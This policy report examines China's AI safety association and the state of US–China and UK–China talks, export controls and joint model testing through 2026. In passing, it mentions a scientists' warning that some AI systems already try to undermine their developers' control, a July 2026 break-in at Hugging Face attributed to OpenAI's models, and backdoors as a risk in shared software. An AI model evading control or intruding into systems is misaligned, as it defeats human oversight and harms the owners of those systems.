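| 18 July 2026 | Evening meeting at the World AI Conference, Shanghai | Expert meeting | **The association**, as organiser |
| 20 September 2026 | US–China trade and AI talks, New York | Government talks | Vice Premier He Lifeng's delegation |
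| September 2026 | Trump–Xi summit, Washington | Government talks | Xi Jinping |
| November 2026 | Trump–Xi meeting, Shenzhen | Government talks | Xi Jinping |

### The Shanghai session with Hinton and Bengio

The association's first large event after Paris was a three-hour plenary session on development and safety, which it organised five months later on the opening day of the 2025 World AI Conference. Three Turing Award winners from abroad, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and David Patterson, spoke alongside Yao, Xue and the heads of CAICT and CCID. According to Concordia AI, this was the first time the conference had explicitly devoted one of its main sessions to safety.

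The session was useful to Chinese researchers who worry about losing control of AI. Two of the most famous scientists in the field joined them, and Shanghai's executive vice mayor and an official from the state planning agency also spoke. Both officials called for international work on AI safety, and the planning official mentioned research on frontier risks.

The session is weaker evidence that Western safety institutes had accepted the association as a counterpart, since neither Hinton nor Bengio runs such an institute. They also had other reasons to be in Shanghai. Both gave keynotes at the conference's main forum and signed a statement at a separate meeting of scientists that week.

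The conference also released a Global AI Governance Action Plan, which proposed shared platforms for safety tests that different countries would recognise, and a framework for sharing information about threats. A body that represents China to foreign institutes would be a natural choice to work on both. But the conference issued the plan in its own name rather than the central government's, and Concordia AI found no publicly identified body responsible for carrying it out.

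### Contacts that did not need the association

Much of the expert discussion in Shanghai that month took place at events not held under the association's name. The separate scientists' meeting was the fourth of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series that Yao helps convene. Its "Shanghai Consensus" called for safety assurances from frontier developers, red lines that outsiders can verify, and investment in systems that are safe by design. Yao, Xue, Fu Ying and scientists from Shanghai AI Lab signed it, as did Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety in the United States.

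Concordia AI, whose chief executive also signed the Shanghai statement, found it more urgent than the earlier statements, which had mostly treated the dangers as lying in the future. The Shanghai signatories warned that some systems were already able and inclined to undermine their developers' efforts to control them.

Yao could also reach senior officials without using the association's name. Before the conference he joined Hinton, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Craig Mundie, an adviser to Microsoft, in a meeting with Chen Jining, Shanghai's Party secretary and a member of the Politburo. Hinton separately met a vice minister of science and technology. The official summaries mention safety only in general terms. Concordia AI thinks Hinton probably raised in private the same frontier risks he discussed on stage. This is plausible but unconfirmed.

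A closed workshop that month, on early warning and crisis coordination for advanced AI, came even closer to the association's declared purpose. Five months earlier, in Paris, the association had called for early warning thresholds. The workshop's co-hosts were Concordia AI, the Carnegie Endowment, two Oxford research groups, and the Tsinghua centres associated with Fu and Xue, but not the association itself. Carnegie, which published the fullest and most favourable study of the association, therefore works with its founders' institutes. This doesn't make the study wrong, but Carnegie is not a distant observer.

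Some of these relationships are much older than the association. CISS and the Brookings Institution in Washington have worked together on AI since October 2019, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). By November 2025, a China–US expert dialogue on AI and international security had held its thirteenth round, in Dubai, with more than 30 people, including the former senior Pentagon official Colin Kahl.

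The Dubai participants discussed how to sort AI risks into tiers and used specific scenarios to test measures for managing them. They also worked on what each side means by "loss of control", according to Tsinghua CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* (2025). Western specialists were still arguing eight months later about what Xi meant by the phrase. A government that received a warning about "loss of control" would need to know whether the sender meant a model that resists shutdown or one that people use to spread banned material.

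Xue himself was on the expert committee that drafted the Singapore Consensus, a 2025 document on AI safety research priorities that drew on more than 100 experts from around the world.

*AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*, a China Focus article from the University of California San Diego, takes an optimistic view of such contacts. It argues that cooperation on governance research survived and even intensified while the two governments were not coordinating on regulation or standards. One of its examples is a meeting on 10 March 2026, at which the US-based Safe AI Forum and scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai compared their countries' rules for frontier AI and discussed international coordination.

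The example supports the claim that people kept talking, but not that they produced technical results together, and Fudan is not a member of the association. Chinese and Western experts evidently had several ways to meet, most of which did not depend on the association.

A scholar at Brookings can call a scholar at Tsinghua, but a government institute may need an official counterpart before it can share a test result or send staff abroad. This leaves a gap for the association to fill. In Paris, Xue had described it as China's counterpart for such institutes, but there is the least evidence for contacts of this kind.

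### The closed meeting of July 2026

The association had its best chance to fill that gap on 18 July 2026, when it organised an evening meeting on frontier AI safety and critical infrastructure, again at the World AI Conference. It had four co-hosts, including CISS and two other Tsinghua institutes. The Institute for AI International Governance, one of the co-hosts, counted more than 70 Chinese and foreign participants.

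The guests included members of the conference delegations from the United Kingdom, the United States, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea and India, and science and technology officials from foreign embassies. The hosts do not name any Western safety institute. Delegations might include people from companies, universities or government, so the British and American ones may not have included anyone from the British institute or its American counterpart, CAISI. The embassy officials are better evidence of contact with governments, though they may have come only to listen and report back.

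All the speakers the hosts name were Chinese. Yao described his Tsinghua team's recent work on safety benchmarks and automating the evaluation of frontier models. He grouped the main risks into misuse, "long-horizon loss of control" and "cognitive erosion". The hosts don't define the last term, which usually refers to people's thinking weakening as they rely on AI.

Xue then spoke about assessing a country's AI capability, and his Tsinghua colleague Xu Wei spoke about safety benchmarks. Xu Jia of Shanghai AI Lab presented a "Safety Capability Maturity Model", which sounds like a scale for grading how developed an organisation's safety practices are.

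A Western evaluator could discuss these subjects productively. Yao also told the guests that AI safety needs open methods, shared standards and evaluations that others can reproduce. If his team publishes its benchmarks in enough detail, a foreign institute can check the results without first settling whether the association is an official body.

In the open discussion, participants talked about how to achieve mutual recognition of standards, which generally means that one country accepts tests done to another's standard. The 2025 action plan had already proposed mutually recognised safety tests a year earlier. The hosts report no joint statement, agreement or planned test.

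This event was smaller than the 2025 plenary, and was part of a conference that officials expected to have more than 140 forums. The closed discussion among seventy people may well have been more useful than a session before a large audience, since an evaluator is more likely to admit in private that a test went badly. Outsiders can't tell from the hosts' short report whether anyone did.

### China's place in the International Network

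China has not joined the International Network of safety institutes. In July 2026 the British institute listed the same ten members that had founded the network in November 2024.

The Network had also dropped "safety" from its name, and the United Kingdom had become its coordinator, according to MLex's *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name*. In July 2026 it met in Seoul, alongside a large machine-learning conference, and completed its first guidance on best practice in evaluating AI. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that people from industry and civil society also attended.

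It is much harder to tell whether China asked to join. No application, refusal or formal observer status is publicly known. DigiChina reported that individual experts attended the San Francisco meeting, but their attendance did not make China an observer. There is also no public sign that the Network adopted the associate status Adan and colleagues had suggested.

India, which announced its own institute in January 2025, a month before the Paris launch, had also not become a member by July 2026, and no other government had joined. The members may have decided not to expand, or they may have avoided discussing expansion because the question of China was awkward. China's absence therefore confirms that founding the association did not lead to membership, but it is weak evidence that the members specifically refused China.

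In practice, the association loses influence over testing methods. The British institute has put the Network's guidance online, so researchers at Shanghai AI Lab or CAICT can read it and apply it to their own tests, but they had no formal say in what it recommends. If Chinese evaluators later develop a different approach, someone will have to reconcile the two methods before either side can rely on the other's results.

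### Britain's talks with Chinese ministries

Britain has the clearest record of regular government talks with China on AI. The two governments held their first AI dialogue in Beijing on 20 May 2025, three months after the association's launch. Sun Xiaobo, head of the Foreign Ministry's arms control department, led the Chinese side, and Chris Jones of the Foreign Office led the British side.

Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* (2025) lists the other participants. Sun brought officials from the NDRC, the science ministry, the industry ministry and the internet regulator. Jones brought officials from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the Cabinet Office, the business department and the embassy.

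According to the Chinese summary, both sides supported "healthy, safe, and orderly" AI development, help for developing countries, and further exchanges. Britain had not published its own summary when Concordia AI wrote. Concordia thought frontier safety might have been on the agenda, given Britain's interest in it, but could not confirm this.

Sun and Jones again chaired a dialogue in Beijing exactly a year later, with the same departments present. MLex's *China, UK hold AI dialogue, back closer governance coordination* (2026) reports that the two sides supported stronger practical cooperation and agreed to keep communicating on global AI governance. Neither the 2025 nor the 2026 list of participants includes the association or the British institute.

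The lists are not quite conclusive about whether the institute attended, because it is part of DSIT and one of its staff could have gone under the department's name. British officials have met the NDRC and the industry ministry, the two bodies most likely to back the association, apparently without needing an introduction from it. Direct contact may be the better route for a warning about a dangerous model, since the internet regulator also attended and can keep a model off the Chinese market.

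Five days after the 2026 dialogue, Britain announced a different kind of arrangement with Australia. Under a memorandum of understanding, the two countries' safety institutes would share information on frontier capabilities and research findings, work together on how to evaluate models, and make staff exchanges possible. The UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* names both institutes and sets out tasks for each.

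No one would expect Britain to offer China the terms it agreed with Australia, a close ally, but the pact is a good standard for judging what "practical cooperation" could mean. Even an agreement to share only published test methods would go further than anything Britain and China have announced. The British government also says its institute shares best practice with research bodies "across the world's major economies". That could include China, but the channels the government names are the Network, which China hasn't joined, and unspecified bilateral partnerships.

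Shortly before the first dialogue, China's ambassador in London, Zheng Zeguang, called for international cooperation on AI and for risk testing. But he warned that "some in the UK" were stretching the idea of national security too far and might hinder scientific cooperation.

### Washington's talks with Beijing

The American government had even less contact with the association's experts. In June 2026 the Asia Society analysts wrote that US officials, including those at CAISI, had not engaged seriously with China's AI safety community, even at international meetings that Chinese experts attended. The Asia Society favours engagement and takes part in unofficial and semi-official talks, so it has some reason to emphasise the lack of contact, but no visit, agreement or joint test between CAISI and the association is publicly known.

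Talks between the two governments on AI risk had stopped after one round in Geneva in May 2024. White House and State Department officials led the American side, and the Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side. The Asia Society analysts think the channel failed to survive the change of president in Washington mainly because the generalists who ran it had no technical capacity or authority over frontier models.

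Trump and Xi agreed to start a new AI dialogue when they met in Beijing in May 2026. According to Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted the talks to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", which would include terrorists and criminals. He thought the talks could begin within four to eight weeks, but they took about four months to begin.

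#### The September talks

The talks took place in New York on Sunday 20 September 2026, between Vice Premier He Lifeng, Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) has one sentence on AI, after several on economics and trade. According to Global Times, the same round covered tariff cuts and new councils on trade and investment.

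Neither outlet names a technical body on either side or gives details of what the delegations said about AI. Paul Triolo had told Reuters in July that at a first meeting the two governments were unlikely to solve any major problems but might try to agree on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model, according to Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

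A few days later, at their summit in Washington, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI-related incidents and to hold an AI dialogue in November, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. Berkowitz (2026) reported in Axios that the White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

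The White House said that Trump and Xi had also agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The change could make technical talks slightly more confusing, because safety researchers normally use "superintelligence" only for systems far more capable than humans.

#### An opening for people who test models

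The most promising news for the association came in November, when Bessent said before travelling to China that he expected the two governments to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a ChinaTechNews article, also reports that Trump was reluctant in September to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

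An exchange about testing would need people who test models, and CAISI has the most expertise on the American side. Shanghai AI Lab, CAICT and Yao's team at Tsinghua could contribute on the Chinese side, but no public role for them or the association has emerged from the talks. Chinese officials may consult them privately. The Foreign Ministry, for example, relies on Xue's institute for advice, but a trade delegation led this dialogue.

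People at Tsinghua had proposed something very similar. On 12 May, the day before Trump's visit to Beijing began, Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, called a sweeping agreement "unrealistic" and suggested narrower projects, such as technical exchanges on safety evaluation, scenario exercises, and ways to communicate about AI incidents. By November the two governments had agreed to an incident channel, and Bessent expected an exchange on testing.

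The overlap is encouraging for those who hope Chinese experts can shape official talks, though such ideas were common in Chinese policy circles. Two days after Xiao, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University also recommended incident reporting and exchanges on how to evaluate models. She added that China would not accept a passive role in risk assessments that the United States had defined alone, a condition American negotiators may encounter again.

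Between the May agreement and the September talks, Chinese officials and think tanks also met an American group that included the Asia Society. MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026) reports that the meeting took place in Beijing on 25 August, with AI on the agenda. The association's experts would fit well in a Track 1.5 dialogue, which brings together officials and private experts, but there is no record that the association took part in this one.

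Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed at the Shenzhen meeting in November that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This was the meeting's best-publicised result, and it is much broader than Xi's 2024 understanding with Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. It is also far from the association's work, because none of the association's published proposals deals with military command, and model testers can't easily check who makes decisions inside an army.

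### The nearest things to joint technical work

As a modest first joint test, the British institute and Shanghai AI Lab could each download the same open-weight model, run the same benchmark in the British software, and compare the scores. Neither would have to share a private model. Like the Network's joint test of Llama, this test might mainly reveal differences in how the two teams set up their tests, which would still be useful.

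In the closest precedents, the British institute met Beijing-AISI, a non-member, in 2024, and Singapore dealt directly with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a member of the association. These contacts are evidence that foreign evaluators can find Chinese partners, but neither was with the association itself.

CAICT made a broader offer in July 2026 at AI for Good, a UN-backed summit in Geneva. It launched an initiative that invites organisations worldwide to pool their benchmarks and their capacity to evaluate foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which developers build other products. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) describe the launch in a Brookings briefing, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

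There is some demand for the idea. Participants in a discussion later that month, for which Tanner and colleagues had prepared the briefing, generally agreed that the world needs independent evaluators beyond the government safety institutes. A Western partner would still have to decide which of CAICT's tests to share, because CAICT's benchmarks cover political sensitivity as well as dangerous capabilities. CAICT issued the invitation under its own name, and Tanner and colleagues do not mention any foreign organisation that has accepted it.

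## Legal and security limits on technical exchange

A Western institute could have good reasons not to test a model with Yao and Xue's colleagues, even if it believed everything the two say about catastrophic risk. One member of the association is under American export restrictions, and another serves China's military industry. Some of the methods evaluators use to find dangerous abilities could also help people build them.

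### The Beijing Academy of AI on the Entity List

On 25 March 2025, six weeks after the Paris launch, the US Commerce Department added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence to its Entity List, which restricts exports of American technology to named foreign organisations. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security wrote in *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) that it listed the academy for acquiring or trying to acquire American items "in support of China's military modernization". The bureau made the same accusation against Beijing Innovation Wisdom Technology, a company whose address is on the same floor of the same building as one of the academy's. It said that the two had developed large AI models and advanced computing chips for defence purposes, but did not specify which had developed what.

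The notice contains no evidence for the accusation. A committee from several departments, including State, Defense and Energy, decides who goes on the list. It must have "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that an organisation has acted against American security or foreign policy interests or may well do so. Those facts may exist, but outsiders can't assess them. The academy criticised the decision and asked the bureau to reverse it, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Chinese AI Academy Asks to Be Removed From Entity List* (2025).

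The committee adds names to the list by majority vote but removes them only by unanimous vote. Even if the US government agreed to remove some Chinese organisations, as Alvin Wang Graylin's contacts in Shanghai hoped, a single department could block the academy's removal.

Exporters now need a licence to send the academy anything that falls under US export rules, including some goods made outside the United States, and officials refuse applications by default. The rules also apply to software source code and technical know-how. An American who shows controlled code to one of the academy's employees may need a licence even if both are in California.

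The listing still permits many kinds of exchange. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Entity List FAQs* (2016), last updated in November 2025, confirms that American companies may deal with listed organisations. The bureau's rules do not restrict imports from these organisations. They also exempt the results of "fundamental research", meaning research whose methods and findings the researchers are free to publish, although data used in a project may still need a licence. A listing does not automatically extend to legally separate affiliates, so this one does not restrict the association's other seven members.

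Under these rules, the academy can probably send its safety test results to an American institute more easily than the institute can reply with its own methods. The research exemption also suits an open benchmark much better than a sensitive test, because a project that restricts publication loses the exemption. Evaluators often keep their hardest questions secret so that developers can't train on them and criminals can't learn from them.

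The list also affects British evaluators. American export rules still apply to controlled technology outside the United States, so a researcher in London who passes American source code to an academy employee may also need a US government licence.

Lawful contact carries some risk too. The bureau treats any dealings with a listed organisation as a "Red Flag" and advises caution, and people who break the licensing rules can face criminal penalties. The Carnegie article in AI Frontiers says that the exact boundaries are unclear for a technical subject like AI, and that a listing is "sure to have a chilling effect".

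For example, Berkeley Lab, an American national laboratory, asks staff in its internal guidance to consider export licensing for visits, personnel exchanges, trips abroad and even guest lectures involving listed organisations. Many of these activities would be legal, but a busy scientist may prefer to decline the invitation. Inviting all eight members of the association to a technical workshop would raise a similar problem, because the academy's staff would be present whenever someone opened an unpublished file.

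CCID, the industry-ministry think tank, would probably also concern a security officer. According to Singer and colleagues, it does testing for the military industry and also works on what it calls the "incubation and conversion" of products of military-civilian innovation, which suggests helping technology move between civilian and military use. The Carnegie study does not connect this work to AI or to anything the association has done. The concern is that a foreign partner can't easily tell where information goes after it reaches CCID, and this would remain true even if the Beijing academy were removed from the Entity List.

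### How safety work can help a rival

American policymakers also worry that technical cooperation might improve Chinese capabilities by accident. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, break that worry into four risks:

- **More capable AI everywhere.** Some safety methods also improve performance. Training a model on human feedback is the standard example.
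- **A bigger gain for the rival.** Evaluators look for ways to get the best out of a model. Telling models to "think step by step" greatly improved their results on many tasks, and is useful to developers as well as testers.
- **Exposure of other secrets.** To estimate what an AI-enabled cyberattack could do to a country's digital infrastructure, researchers may need to know a lot about that infrastructure.
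- **An opening for sabotage.** A partner could hide a backdoor in shared software or misuse shared computers.

They then compare four kinds of joint work, and judge that rivals could more easily research verification and write shared protocols together than build common infrastructure or evaluate models. They do not advise against the two harder kinds.

Verification here means confirming a claim, such as how much computing power a company used to train a model. The partners can agree beforehand on exactly what each will see. Under the Open Skies Treaty, for example, countries let each other's aircraft photograph their territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. Verification still has risks, since an inspector in a data centre might learn about its security systems. Developing verification tools in the open and rewarding anyone who finds a flaw would make it harder to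 keep a backdoor hidden.

Shared protocols are written procedures and good practices that mostly record what both sides already know, so there is less to leak. One of the paper's examples is the company pledge that CAICT published in December 2024, so a member of the association already works in one of the two easier areas. The discussion of mutually recognised standards at the association's July 2026 meeting also falls in this area.

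Protocols can still serve national interests. Bucknall and colleagues mention standards that Chinese organisations pushed through the International Telecommunication Union and that China could then apply to foreign companies. They consider such misuse "more the exception than the rule", a milder view than that of the American critics who see Chinese standards work as a bid for advantage.

The paper compares risks but not benefits, so a topic it ranks as safe could still offer little benefit. Scott Singer, who led the Carnegie study of the association, is one of its 22 authors, none of whom lists a Chinese institution. The ranking is therefore a Western judgement about safe cooperation between rivals, and nobody has shown that Chinese evaluators would judge the same topics safe.

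### Two topics compared

A meeting with the association could cover both a shared vocabulary for AI incidents and a joint test of models' cyberattack skills, but the two seem very different when assessed against the four risks.

| Risk | Shared incident vocabulary | Joint test of cyberattack skills |
|---|---|---|
| More capable AI everywhere | Almost none; the terms describe events, not techniques | Low, although developers may start training models to score well |
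| A bigger gain for the rival | Very little, since both sides get the same definitions | Higher; partners learn how to draw out a model's best hacking, and gain a score to improve |
| Exposure of other secrets | Little from definitions; more once someone files a detailed report | High if the tasks copy real networks or use unpublished flaws |
| An opening for sabotage | Little, beyond slanting the definitions | Higher if partners need access to each other's models and test systems |

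The vocabulary would immediately help officials decide which events belong in the new US–China incident channel, which they can't use well until they know. One government might classify the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models as loss of control, another as cybercrime, and a third as a company's failed experiment. Officials would also have to decide how serious an incident must be before anyone reports it, and who should receive the details.

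According to Graylin and colleagues, speakers at the 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai proposed a common list of incident types, a reporting format and thresholds for deciding what needs attention first. They borrowed the idea from private international law, in which countries keep their own rules but agree on how those rules fit together. Graylin considered it the clearest practical proposal he heard that week.

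However, the cyber test is more valuable than the vocabulary if the partners can run it safely, because only the test would show how dangerous a particular model is.

A reasonable compromise would be to use only published hacking tasks and open-weight models, so that neither side reveals private tasks or its best techniques. Bucknall and colleagues think general testing platforms such as Britain's Inspect probably don't expose sensitive information. The two sides could also study the reliability of tests. For example, a model that saw the questions during training will score too high, and both countries have an interest in catching that. They could begin with questions about false or biased content, which have little to do with national security.

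### The Brookings proposal

In July 2026, two months after Trump and Xi agreed to hold talks on AI, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) proposed a deliberately modest arrangement in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, written for the Brookings Institution. Technical experts from government agencies in both countries would meet regularly to share what they know about assessing and reducing risks, and neither side would have to give anything up in return.

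They suggested starting with three risks:

- AI that helps people carry out cyberattacks
- AI that makes biological, chemical or nuclear weapons easier to build or use
- unreliable AI, including false answers and faulty code, that could cause a catastrophe in critical infrastructure

For each risk, the experts would compare how they test models before release and what they do about the problems they find. Red lines and limits on releases could come later, if at all, once the two sides had rebuilt some trust. MacCarthy and Schonander would keep export controls out of the talks and avoid pressing China to give up open-source models, since Beijing would see such pressure as an attempt to hold back its industry.

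This list is in some tension with the paper by Bucknall and colleagues. Tests for cyberattacks and weapons are among the most sensitive work evaluators do, which makes them some of the hardest to discuss in technical detail, but they also cover the subjects Beijing seems readiest to talk about. Graylin left Shanghai thinking that proposals about loss of control would probably make no progress with Chinese regulators, while joint efforts against criminals and terrorists had better prospects.

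MacCarthy and Schonander partly avoid the difficulty by asking for an exchange of practices instead of joint tests. An American expert can explain how a laboratory recruits biologists to question a model and still keep the questions confidential. This seems sensible, though the experts would have to decide in each case how much detail an explanation needs to be useful.

Access to American models is also off their agenda because the subject has become too sensitive in Washington. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos model had found previously unknown software flaws. The company gave selected organisations access so that they could strengthen their defences, and the group grew to 150 in 15 countries, none of them Chinese. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a request from a Chinese think tank. In July the US government was still limiting the later Mythos 5 to approved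 American users. Shanghai AI Lab had tested other closed American models as an ordinary customer, but it could not test Mythos 5 that way.

Restrictions may also come from China. Reuters and the Financial Times reported in July that Beijing was considering tighter export controls on its most advanced models, although the heads of Chinese laboratories told Graylin that they had felt no pressure to keep their models closed.

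The Brookings proposal does not mention the association. MacCarthy and Schonander want experts from government agencies, so Yao's team or Shanghai AI Lab could take part only if Beijing sent them along with its officials. They blame the failure of the 2024 Geneva talks on Washington sending technical people while Beijing sent diplomats and political officials, whereas the Asia Society analysts blamed the generalists who ran the channel. Both explanations imply that the next meeting needs people who have tested models, and several of the association's members employ such people.

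### American bills and funding rules

As of early December 2026, the United States does not appear to have enacted a general ban on research with China. Congress has come close, and federal agencies have also been moving toward one.

The broadest recent attempt to limit exchange was the SAFE Research Act, which would have denied federal research money to scientists and institutions that work with "hostile foreign entities", according to STM's *SAFE Research Act sparks debate over international collaboration*. The House of Representatives put it in its version of the annual defence bill, but the Senate did not. The Star's *US Congress unveils bill with curbs on China tech investment* (2025) reports that negotiators left it out of the final text in December 2025, after opponents including the American Physical Society warned that it would punish honest mistakes and end valuable projects. The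 American Institute of Physics notes that the final bill extended a narrower measure for a year. That measure discourages the Pentagon from funding fundamental research with certain Chinese and Russian institutions, but allows exceptions.

A newer bill, the *Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act*, would affect the association more directly. It would stop recipients of federal research funding from using that money to work with any organisation on a US restricted list, including the Beijing academy. As drafted, the bill counts shared datasets and software, joint laboratories and personnel exchanges as collaboration. A senator introduced a companion version on 14 May 2026, and AIP's entry on the *Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act of 2026* (2026) showed no co-sponsors or further action by June.

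The National Science Foundation (NSF) may impose a similar ban without a new law. On 8 July it announced one for the projects it funds, which it intended to introduce in the fiscal year that began in October 2026, according to Ohio State University. The plan draws on 12 government lists. *NSF's China Entity Ban Risks Undermining Scientific Collaboration* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, names the Entity List as one of them. The lead scientists on an NSF project could not work with the Beijing academy on that project, even on research they meant to publish. That would rule out much of the collaboration that the export rules allow.

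In October 2026 John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, asked the Pentagon to add 58 Chinese universities and 62 laboratories to another list, according to AsiaOne's *Lawmaker calls for US research funding curbs on more Chinese schools* (2026). The universities included Tsinghua, where the association has its address. The Pentagon can't fund research at any institution that works with a university on that list, so if Tsinghua were added, an American university might have to choose between its defence grants and a project with Yao or Xue. This was only a request, but Moolenaar has influence over the subject.

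The White House budget office has proposed the widest restriction in a draft rule on federal grants. The rule is modeled on the law that stops scientists from using NASA money to work with China. Research groups fear it could end federal support for work with China's leading universities, which would include Tsinghua and Peking University. China Daily's *Proposed US rule triggers fears of research decoupling* (2026) reports that the public submitted nearly 500,000 comments, and that the Senate voted in August to block the rule until 11 December.

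These measures mostly attach conditions to research funding, so they would not stop CAISI officials from meeting the association. They would mainly affect universities, where much of the existing cooperation takes place. Bucknall and colleagues found that China overtook Britain in 2017 as the main foreign partner of American researchers on AI safety papers, and remained so through the years they counted. Washington could end up letting its officials talk to the association's experts while cutting off contact between those experts and many of the American academics who know them best.
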